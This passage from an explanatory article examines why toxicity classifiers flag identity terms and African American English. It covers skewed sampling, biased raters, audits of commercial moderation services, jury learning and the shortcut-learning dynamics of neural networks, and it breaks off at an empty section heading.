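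Inflated scores show up in pairs of a harmless comment from the group and a toxic one from the background. A group with few harmless comments has few such pairs. Borkan and colleagues showed the effect by randomly removing half of the harmless examples containing "gay" from the template set, which left 1,136 examples with the word, two-thirds of them toxic. By their formula, the weight of these pairs falls from 25% to about 17%. They did not change the model, an early version of Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service, Perspective API. Yet its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if it had become less biased.

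This flaw is serious because a shortage of harmless comments causes the bias. On real data, pinned AUC would tend to understate the bias for the words most affected. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes reporting the three component AUCs separately instead. The first uses only comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic background comments, and is low if the harmless comments score too high. The third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless background comments, and is low if the toxic comments score too low.

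Perspective did improve on the balanced templates, where pinned AUC is a sound measure. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 in the first version to 0.96 in the sixth, after Jigsaw had applied repairs like those described above.

### Collecting abuse by keyword

On Wikipedia, the skew came from how people used the word "gay". Researchers can add further skew when they choose which posts to collect. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain as few as ten abusive ones. Researchers who need thousands of examples often search for words or topics that attract abuse.

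Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy did this for a collection of 16,165 tweets published in 2016, which became the field's most frequently used dataset. Their search brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, a large share of them sexist. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in it by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, abusive) = log [ P(word, abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

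This measure is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. For "gay" in the Wikipedia data, the ratio inside the brackets is 3% / 0.5%, or 6. In one Twitter dataset, the words most strongly tied to abuse were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, sampled almost at random, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most about 5% of the 500 were abusive, so more than nine in ten of the flags were wrong.

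The abusive tweets also came mostly from a few accounts. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising one person's usual subjects and phrasing. Two other research teams had given their models information about each tweet's author, which improved the results on this dataset but would probably do little elsewhere.

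Wiegand and colleagues also tested classifiers on datasets they had not been trained on, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80.5 on held-out tweets from the same collection and between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. For a classifier trained on an enlarged version of the Wikipedia comments, which was closer to a random sample, the score fell only from 88.2 to 85.8 on the nearly random Twitter data. The datasets differ in platform and in what they count as abuse, so sampling may not explain the whole drop. The football experiment is clearer evidence because its training and test data both came from Twitter.

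Focused sampling also links identity words to abuse. In a smaller dataset built this way, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a set of posts from Facebook pages on contentious subjects, common Arabic names such as Nahid were associated with abuse.

More careful sampling removes much of the football problem, but identity words remain among the strongest signs of abuse. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) uses four datasets whose makers avoided searching by keyword or author, one each from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. "Gay" and "women" were among the ten strongest signs of hate speech on Reddit, as were "jews", "islam" and "muslim" on Gab. Twitter's top ten had no ordinary identity words. Averaged over the four platforms, "white", "black" and "jews" ranked second, third and fourth.

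The link between identity words and toxicity is much stronger in some datasets than in others. Civil Comments is a collection of about 450,000 comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of identity. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, found mentions of identity in 61% of its toxic comments and 40% of the others. A mention therefore multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 1.5, compared with 13 for "gay" on Wikipedia, though the Civil Comments figure combines mentions of gay people with mentions of men, Christians and all other groups.

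### Five commercial services

By the mid-2020s the problem was well known, and companies that sold moderation software had had years to fix it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested how much progress they had made. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, which remained separate from Google's main service. The researchers could see only the scores that the services returned.

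The texts came from four datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The abuse in Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or insinuation, without slurs. For example, one ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. People wrote the texts in SBIC, while software generated much of ToxiGen.

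Each cell gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate, in percent:

| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
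| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

The 33.2% false negative rate that Hartmann and colleagues give for OpenAI's system on ToxiGen is probably wrong. Half the texts are hateful, so an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6% would mean that the system missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

With that correction, four of the five services missed more than half of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, and Perspective missed three-quarters. The choice of threshold partly explains these misses. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts but produced more false alarms. Perspective's excellent results on Civil Comments are somewhat suspect because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset.

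The auditors compared groups mainly by pinned AUC. They had balanced the hateful and harmless texts within each group, which avoids the distortion that its inventors found. These are the values on ToxiGen, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Group mentioned | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
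| Disabled | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Female | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Jewish | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latinx | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslim | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The ranking of groups depends heavily on the dataset. On HateXplain, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all did better on texts about LGBTQIA+ people than on texts about any other group.

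Google's service produced the most extreme errors. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so it must have been wrong about at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its false positive rate reached 99% for the worst-affected group. The service may have learned identity words as signs of hate, but the design of the audit could also explain these errors. Google's service returns separate scores for many categories, including "Religion & belief" and "Health", and the auditors used the highest score among the categories they judged relevant. If those two were included, the service may have correctly given a text about Judaism or disability a high score for its subject, which the audit then counted as a detection of hate.

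A second experiment distinguishes between these explanations better because it changes only the identity word. Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, using the templates from the Wikipedia study and real sentences from HateXplain. "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 compared with "straight", on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and in both sets of sentences. Words for Latinx people mostly lowered it slightly compared with "white". Amazon's service reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's was the least affected overall. Google's showed no large difference between "Muslim" and "Christian", as would be expected if it were reacting to religion in general.

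The skew also persists in newer data. People labelled 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing these ordinary identity words as hateful, and 97% of those containing words for Muslims.

Finally, two of the auditors read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, using estimates of how much each word contributed to the score. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, between 15% and 20% of Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's, and 6% of Perspective's. Other false positives condemned hate speech or used reclaimed slurs. Among the false negatives, between 19% and 28% were implicit hate, and a further 8% to 15% referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name. The auditors conclude that the services rely on identity words, so they flag harmless texts that contain them and miss hateful texts that do not. The evidence fits this conclusion, although implicit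 hate is hard to recognise even for a system without this weakness. The two auditors disagreed with the dataset's own label in 2% to 13% of the supposed errors and were unsure about another 9% to 18%, so the true error rates are somewhat uncertain.

Perspective's low share of neutral mentions is consistent with Jigsaw's repairs having worked, but outsiders cannot establish the cause. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that researchers could measure its biases but not trace them to a source. Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the data or how, and it retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*,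 the service will close after 31 December 2026. The reviewers have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that others can still study what it did.

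## Patterns that come from the people who label the data

The raters of the Wikipedia comments were mostly right, and "gay" became a sign of toxicity because harmless comments containing it were scarce. But a model can learn an unintended pattern even from a well-balanced sample if the raters misjudge a certain kind of post. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmless posts with a phrase from some dialect, and raters who don't know the dialect mark 600 of them as offensive. Training pushes the model's score for the phrase towards 0.6, which matches the labels.

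If the same kind of raters labelled the test posts, the usual test would lead an engineer to choose the wrong classifier. One that flags every post with the phrase would be marked right on 60% of those posts, and one that correctly flags none of them would be marked right on 40%. Adding more harmless examples, which partly repaired the Wikipedia model, would not help, because the raters would mark 60% of the new examples as offensive too.

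### African American English in two Twitter datasets

Many Black Americans and some other people use African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

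Sap and colleagues traced the problem to two widely used collections of tweets. The first contains 24,783 tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive or neither. The second contains 99,996 tweets, which crowdworkers marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. To estimate the dialect of each tweet, Sap and colleagues used a program that had learned from 60 million tweets and census data which words are typical of Black and of white Americans. The program's estimate that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the first dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35).

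The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and split its errors by dialect. Each error rate in the table is the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier wrongly gave that label.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
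| Second dataset: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly called harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

On the first dataset, the classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it wrongly called nearly half of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect offensive. This is possible because there were few such tweets, as a calculation from the paper's figures shows. The model erred on 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect and 46.3% of the non-offensive ones, so the non-offensive ones made up at most 0.057 / 0.463, or about 12%. At least 87% of the tweets in the dialect were therefore labeled offensive, compared with 77% of the whole dataset. A model can achieve high accuracy on such data by flagging almost everything in the dialect.

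The 46.3% could be too high or too low as a measure of how often the model flags harmless tweets. Tweets labelled as hate speech also count as "non-offensive" here, so some of the errors may be hateful tweets that the model put in the milder category. The researchers also counted errors against the labels whose accuracy is in question, so if a rater wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the model agreed, that counts as a correct prediction.

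Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This gap is narrower, as one would expect if many Black authors often tweet in standard English. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

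None of this proves that the raters were at fault. A search for hate speech vocabulary also collects tweets in which Black authors use reclaimed words among themselves, so the sample was probably skewed as well. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that models may learn to link the dialect with abuse even when the labels are perfect. Separating the raters' effect from the sample's required an experiment on the raters.

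### Telling raters the dialect

Sap and colleagues hired crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. In the first, 110 workers saw only the tweet. In the second, 143 workers also saw the program's guess at its dialect, and in the third, 81 workers read that the author was likely to be of a certain race. These are the answers for tweets in African American English:

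| What the workers saw | Could offend anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offends me: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Either kind of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race significantly changed whether the workers themselves took offence.

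The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the difference must come from the raters and what they had in mind. But workers in the second and third conditions learned more than the dialect or the race. Their instructions also said that a variant of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in African American English or when Black people use them, which nearly told them how to rate such tweets. Some workers may also have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Since about three-quarters of them were white and nobody independently established which tweets were harmless, the experiment shows that changing the instructions changes the labels, but not that the new labels are correct. Knowing that instructions have this effect is still useful to a company writing guidelines for its reviewers.

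### Swear words or grammar

A classifier might react to the grammar of African American English, as in "he be working out" for something he does regularly, or only to words that count as swearing elsewhere. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained newer language models on the same two datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets in the dialect. They then used software to replace the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "man" for a form of the n-word or "butt" for "ass".

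| Share of the tweets with swear words | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| First dataset: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Second dataset: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Second dataset: hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Word choice matters a great deal. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated this part of the work in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the effect, but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words.

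Much of the problem remained after the rewording, though. Harris and colleagues conclude that the reworded tweets got similar results to the full set of 50,000, but the first model labeled only 28.5% of the full set offensive, less than half the rate for the reworded tweets. Flaws in the rewording software may be part of the reason. When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some replacements were also hardly neutral. "Brittany dry butt" got the same labels as the original, offensive from one model and abusive from the other.

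To study grammar, the researchers searched the 50,000 tweets for phrases typical of four features of the dialect. The first model classified between 27.9% and 28.7% of the tweets with each of the three most common features as offensive, almost exactly the rate for the full set. The fourth feature appeared in only 138 tweets. This suggests that one more grammatical marker makes little difference to how the model classifies a tweet that is already in the dialect. It does not show that grammar is harmless, because Harris and colleagues did not compare these tweets with the same sentences in standard English, a comparison they leave to future work.

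Some of the problem may also come from how the category is defined rather than from the raters. Harris and colleagues describe the first dataset's "offensive" category as covering any text that contains profanity, whether or not it does harm. A rater who marks "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive has therefore followed the definition. The mistake comes later, when someone uses a classifier trained on these labels to decide which tweets to remove.

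### How strong the other measurements are

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers flagged African American English at substantially higher rates. The gap mostly shrank but persisted when they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, which suggests that word choice explains much of the effect but not all of it. Because the pattern appeared in all five datasets, it is unlikely that one careless group of raters was responsible.

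*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools on text from YouTube, Twitter and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the tools showed a bias against expressions from African American English, even after statistical controls for grammar, type of vocabulary and meaning. This is better evidence than a plain difference in averages, because people who write in different dialects may also write about different things.

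In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a freely available classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English, and the average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for African American English. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the African American English tweets, so no single threshold would have closed the gap.

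The study is weak evidence about how much of that gap is error. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, did not match the tweets in the two dialects for content, and identified the dialect with the same kind of program that Sap and colleagues used. One of his examples of African American English is the single abbreviation "Smh" ("shaking my head"), and one of his standard English examples celebrates a college football championship. He also did not test the successor that toxic-bert's makers already recommend. His explanation, that the dialect was too rare in the training data, is plausible, but the experiment cannot show whether the cause was that or biased labels.

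Researchers still rely heavily on the early experiments. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites Sap and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues for its claim that moderation penalises dialect. The existence of a bias is well supported across many models and datasets, but the detailed error rates by dialect come from small networks from 2019 and are little evidence of the size of the gap in systems that platforms run today.

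### Who the raters are

Labels depend on who gives them, and dialect is one case of this wider problem. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which women were more likely than men to label a post about gender as sexist. It also cites a finding that experts and crowdworkers are prone to similar biases, so hiring experts may not solve the problem.

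*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) looked at raters' beliefs as well as their identities. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A model trained on such labels can therefore flag harmless posts by Black authors and miss attacks on them. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched the ratings of high scorers better than those of other raters, but this does not prove that high scorers labelled its training data.

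Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested directly whether a classifier takes on the norms of one group. They used 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated by ten workers, and kept those that had ratings from both men and women. For each comment they drew ten ratings at random from the men, then ten from the women, then ten from a mixture, allowing the same rating to come up more than once, and averaged each set. Repeating this gave them ten classifiers of each kind. These are the shares of toxic comments that the classifiers caught:

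| | Men's labels as the test | Women's labels as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Trained on women's labels | 47% | 43% |

Changing who labelled the test data made a difference of four percentage points, compared with one point for changing who labelled the training data. Both kinds of classifier did worse when tested on women's labels, including the kind trained on women's labels. Binns and colleagues describe this as more false positives on women's judgments. But the classifiers caught a lower share of the comments women labelled toxic, which means more false negatives, and they were about equally good at passing harmless comments on both sets of labels.

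The women's labels may have been harder to predict. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did (0.468 against 0.494, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each comment also had fewer women than men rating it, and drawing ten ratings from a smaller group does not add opinions. The experiment is more useful for its method of keeping separate test sets for separate groups of raters than as a finding about men and women, since a single test set would have hidden the difference. Binns and colleagues say they did not intend to draw general conclusions about gender.

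### Correcting the labels

If the pattern comes from the labels, the obvious fix is to change them. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting the training data reduced bias against African American English more than common debiasing techniques did. This is to be expected, since a method that leaves the labels alone still trains the model to reproduce them.

But in that work, software made the correction by producing synthetic labels that took the dialect into account, which is far cheaper than paying speakers of the dialect to reread tens of thousands of tweets. A program could do this, for example, by translating each tweet into standard English, classifying the translation and copying the result back to the original. No speaker of the dialect would have confirmed the label. If the translation tones down a real insult, an abusive tweet becomes a training example labeled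 harmless. A classifier that learned from the old labels can also bring back some of their bias.

Relabelling everything written in African American English as harmless would be worse. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women and Black disabled and LGBT people also face harassment from within the Black community, and some of that abuse is in the dialect. The comparison is good evidence that a repair should start with the labels, but much weaker evidence that software can supply the right ones.

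### Whose judgment makes a label correct

Calling a label biased assumes that some other label would be right. The right label is fairly easy to identify for "I saw his ass yesterday", because a speaker of the dialect can confirm that a rater who takes it for an insult has misunderstood it. It is much harder to identify when everybody understands the comment but people disagree about whether it goes too far. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments. The raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time.

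The usual answer is majority vote, and it has real merits. It cancels out individual slips, and it gives everyone on a platform the same rule. If each of five raters independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

By the same calculation, if 80% of the available raters misread some dialect in the same way and the other 20% read it correctly, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will be wrong 94% of the time. Voting strengthens errors that most raters share, while removing those that vary from person to person. It also makes the task look easier than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

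Another answer is to let the community in question decide, since its members know what their words mean and are subject to the moderation. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral about contested norms, and that some communities may legitimately want stricter or looser rules than others. This is the strongest option where the dispute is about meaning, as with dialect. But members of a community also disagree with each other, and those abused by other members may be a minority among the raters. On a large platform, a post also reaches several communities at once, and somebody has to decide which one's judgment applies.

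Gordon and colleagues propose that the builder of a classifier should choose a jury. Their model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's past ratings and the groups the rater belongs to. The builder specifies the jury's composition, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four racial groups. The software then draws many matching juries from the pool of 17,280 raters and predicts every juror's score. It averages the scores within each jury and takes the median across juries. It can also report how many juries would have decided otherwise. The composition can vary by subject, so that a jury scoring a comment about a religion includes more followers of that religion.

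The best argument for using a jury is that any classifier favors some people's judgment over others', and a jury makes that choice visible. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they gave non-white people a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times theirs. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the jury model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody.

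The jurors' verdicts are still predictions. Each rater had scored only about 31 comments on average, and an error of 0.62 is large when the line between toxic and non-toxic is at 1. Taking the median across many juries protects against a few badly predicted jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it helps less if the model is wrong about most of them in the same way. A jury also cannot include people who never rated anything, so if none of the raters speak a dialect, the model cannot supply a verdict from its speakers. The builder can also pick a jury that will give the answer they want, which is why Gordon and colleagues make their claim for juries "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

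## Why training favours the easier cue

Skewed samples and biased labels explain how a cue comes to predict the label, but not why a model would rely on that cue when the data also contains better evidence. If a comment names a minority and abuses somebody, the abuse is a more reliable sign of a violation than the name. A model may still rely mainly on the name, because how much it uses a cue depends on how easy the cue is to learn as well as how reliable it is.

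### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often a cue matches the label, so a cue with a predictivity of 0.9 gives the right answer nine times in ten. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from its input and use it. A single word in a comment is presumably very available, whereas an insult may be less so because it can depend on how ten ordinary words combine.

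Hermann and colleagues generated artificial examples so that they could vary predictivity and availability separately. Each example was a list of 100 numbers that carried two hidden features. One feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. They made the other more available by multiplying it by a larger factor, so that it accounted for more of the input. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Because using both features can be the right strategy, the researchers measured bias as how much more a network relied on the amplified feature than the best possible classifier would. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, had almost no bias. Adding one layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and deeper networks had more.

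Experiments with photographs gave a similar result. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appear against a matching background. The researchers set the bird's predictivity at 0.99, yet the network's accuracy depended on the background far more than an optimal classifier's would. Removing the background's colour or parts of the background made the network better at recognising birds against mismatched backgrounds.

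Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with one nonlinear layer. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

where *a* is the amplification and *μ* rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a *μ* of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. By this rule, the less predictive feature wins once its amplification is about 24% greater. The proof assumes that examples of each class vary little and replaces the network's exact formula with an approximation. It gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size.

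Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones, or instead of them. Researchers do not agree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects more than half a dozen definitions, including functions that a small network can learn and features that a linear model can read off before training starts. The bias is often useful because a simple rule that fits the data is more likely than a complicated one to hold for new examples.

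A network may also fail to learn a feature that perfectly predicts the label if that feature is complicated. Paren used puzzles in which each feature is a string of bits whose value depends on whether an unknown half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn. One dataset had five short features that each matched the label 60% of the time and a longer one that always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a plainer network fitted nearly all the training data. In most settings, neither learned to use the perfect feature properly once it reached ten bits. Across the experiments, the Transformers handled noisy features better and complicated ones worse than the plainer networks, but they also had about 35 times as many parameters (adjustable weights) and different training settings.

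### A cue that is right 95% of the time

A small example shows how a cue gets in the way of a better feature. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on 1,000 comments. Let *t* be +1 if a comment is abusive and −1 if it is not, and let *c* be +1 if it contains a certain group's name and −1 if it does not. The label *y*, also +1 or −1, matches the true feature *t* in all 1,000 comments and the cue *c* in 950. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

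log-odds that the comment is abusive = *w*ₖ*c* + *w*ₜ*t*

where *w*ₖ is the weight on the cue and *w*ₜ the weight on the true feature.

If the model gives a comment's correct label a probability of *q*, its error on that comment is 1 − *q*. Under cross-entropy loss, each comment pushes each weight by this error, up if the input matches the label and down if it does not. When both weights are zero, every *q* is 0.5, so the average push is 0.5 on *w*ₜ and 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45 on *w*ₖ. The cue has no advantage, which fits the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased.

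Suppose the true feature is hard to extract, which we can represent crudely by coding it as +0.1 or −0.1. The push on its weight becomes ten times smaller, and each unit of weight also changes the score by a tenth as much. The true feature's contribution to the score therefore starts growing at a rate of 0.005, 90 times slower than the cue's 0.45, so at first the model learns almost only the cue.

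A model that uses only the cue does best when it gives the label indicated by the cue a probability of 0.95. Its weight on the cue settles at ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. These are the errors that remain:

| | Comments | Error on each | Contribution to the average push towards the true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue matches the label | 950 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Cue misleads | 50 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
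| All | 1,000 | | 0.095 |

The push towards the true feature has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, before any reduction for its smaller coding. Half of the remaining push comes from the 5% of comments where the cue misleads.

With enough training, this simple model classifies the 50 misclassified comments correctly, because the true feature's contribution keeps growing and the weight on the cue falls back towards about 1.47. A larger model with enough weights can instead memorise the right answer for each of the 50, since each probably contains something unique, such as an odd phrase. Those errors then disappear, and the push towards the true feature halves to 0.0475. Only those comments were holding down the weight on the cue, so that weight can grow again, which shrinks the remaining errors and weakens the push further. The finished model fits all its training data but still gets new comments wrong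 whenever the cue is misleading.

### Gradient starvation

Researchers call this weakening of the push "gradient starvation". The gradient is the list of slopes that determines how each weight changes. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and described how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines starvation exactly: one feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two are linked in the training examples. The proof applies to a two-class task with two weakly linked features and a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly.

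Their best-known demonstration uses handwritten digits. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the researchers coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%. The same method reached 73.0% on greyscale images, so the network could learn the shapes. The researchers had also flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time and colour was the more predictive cue during training. The experiment is therefore not a clean case of an easy cue beating a more reliable one.

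Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an imagined chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows, which leaves no errors from which it could learn chess. They see the failure to learn chess as the fault, since following the arrows does no harm in itself. Starvation can even help when the strong features also hold for new data, because neglecting the weak ones protects the network from overfitting.

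### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

The 95% example suggests that extra capacity could make the problem worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in experiments on two image datasets, reported in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They grouped the images by label and cue and recorded the error on the group where the model did worst. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, the cue was gender, and large models did worst on blond men.

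| Model size | Worst-group error, CelebA | Worst-group error, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Models large enough to fit all training data | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average error on both datasets, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have chosen them.

These results depend on how the models were trained. Sagawa and colleagues gave examples from small groups extra weight, so that every group counted equally. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group. The weighting therefore helped small models, but larger size cancelled the benefit. This makes sense because weighting multiplies an example's error, so it has little effect once a model has memorised the example and the error is close to zero.

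One explanation is that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorisation. Suppose a cue misleads on 50 of 1,000 examples, and the true feature is so noisy that the model can read it correctly in only 800. The model must memorise 50 examples if it relies on the cue and 200 if it relies on the true feature, so it tends to rely on the cue. If the true feature were easy to read in every example, relying on it would require no memorisation, and the model would tend to use it instead.

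Simulations supported this account. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when most examples followed the cue and the cue was less noisy than the true feature. When the groups were equal in size, or the cue was removed, larger models did better on the worst group too. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently large linear model can get at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong while a small one gets less than a quarter wrong. The theorem applies only when at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the cue, a more extreme imbalance than most real datasets have.

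As a further check, the researchers cut the larger CelebA groups down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. The large model's worst-group error fell to 15.1%, lower than that of the small model trained on all the data. This is strong evidence that imbalance, rather than model size alone, caused the failure, though only for images. A modern language model has far more parameters than a platform has labelled comments, but it has also already learned a lot from earlier training, so the result may not carry over.

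### Learning the cue first

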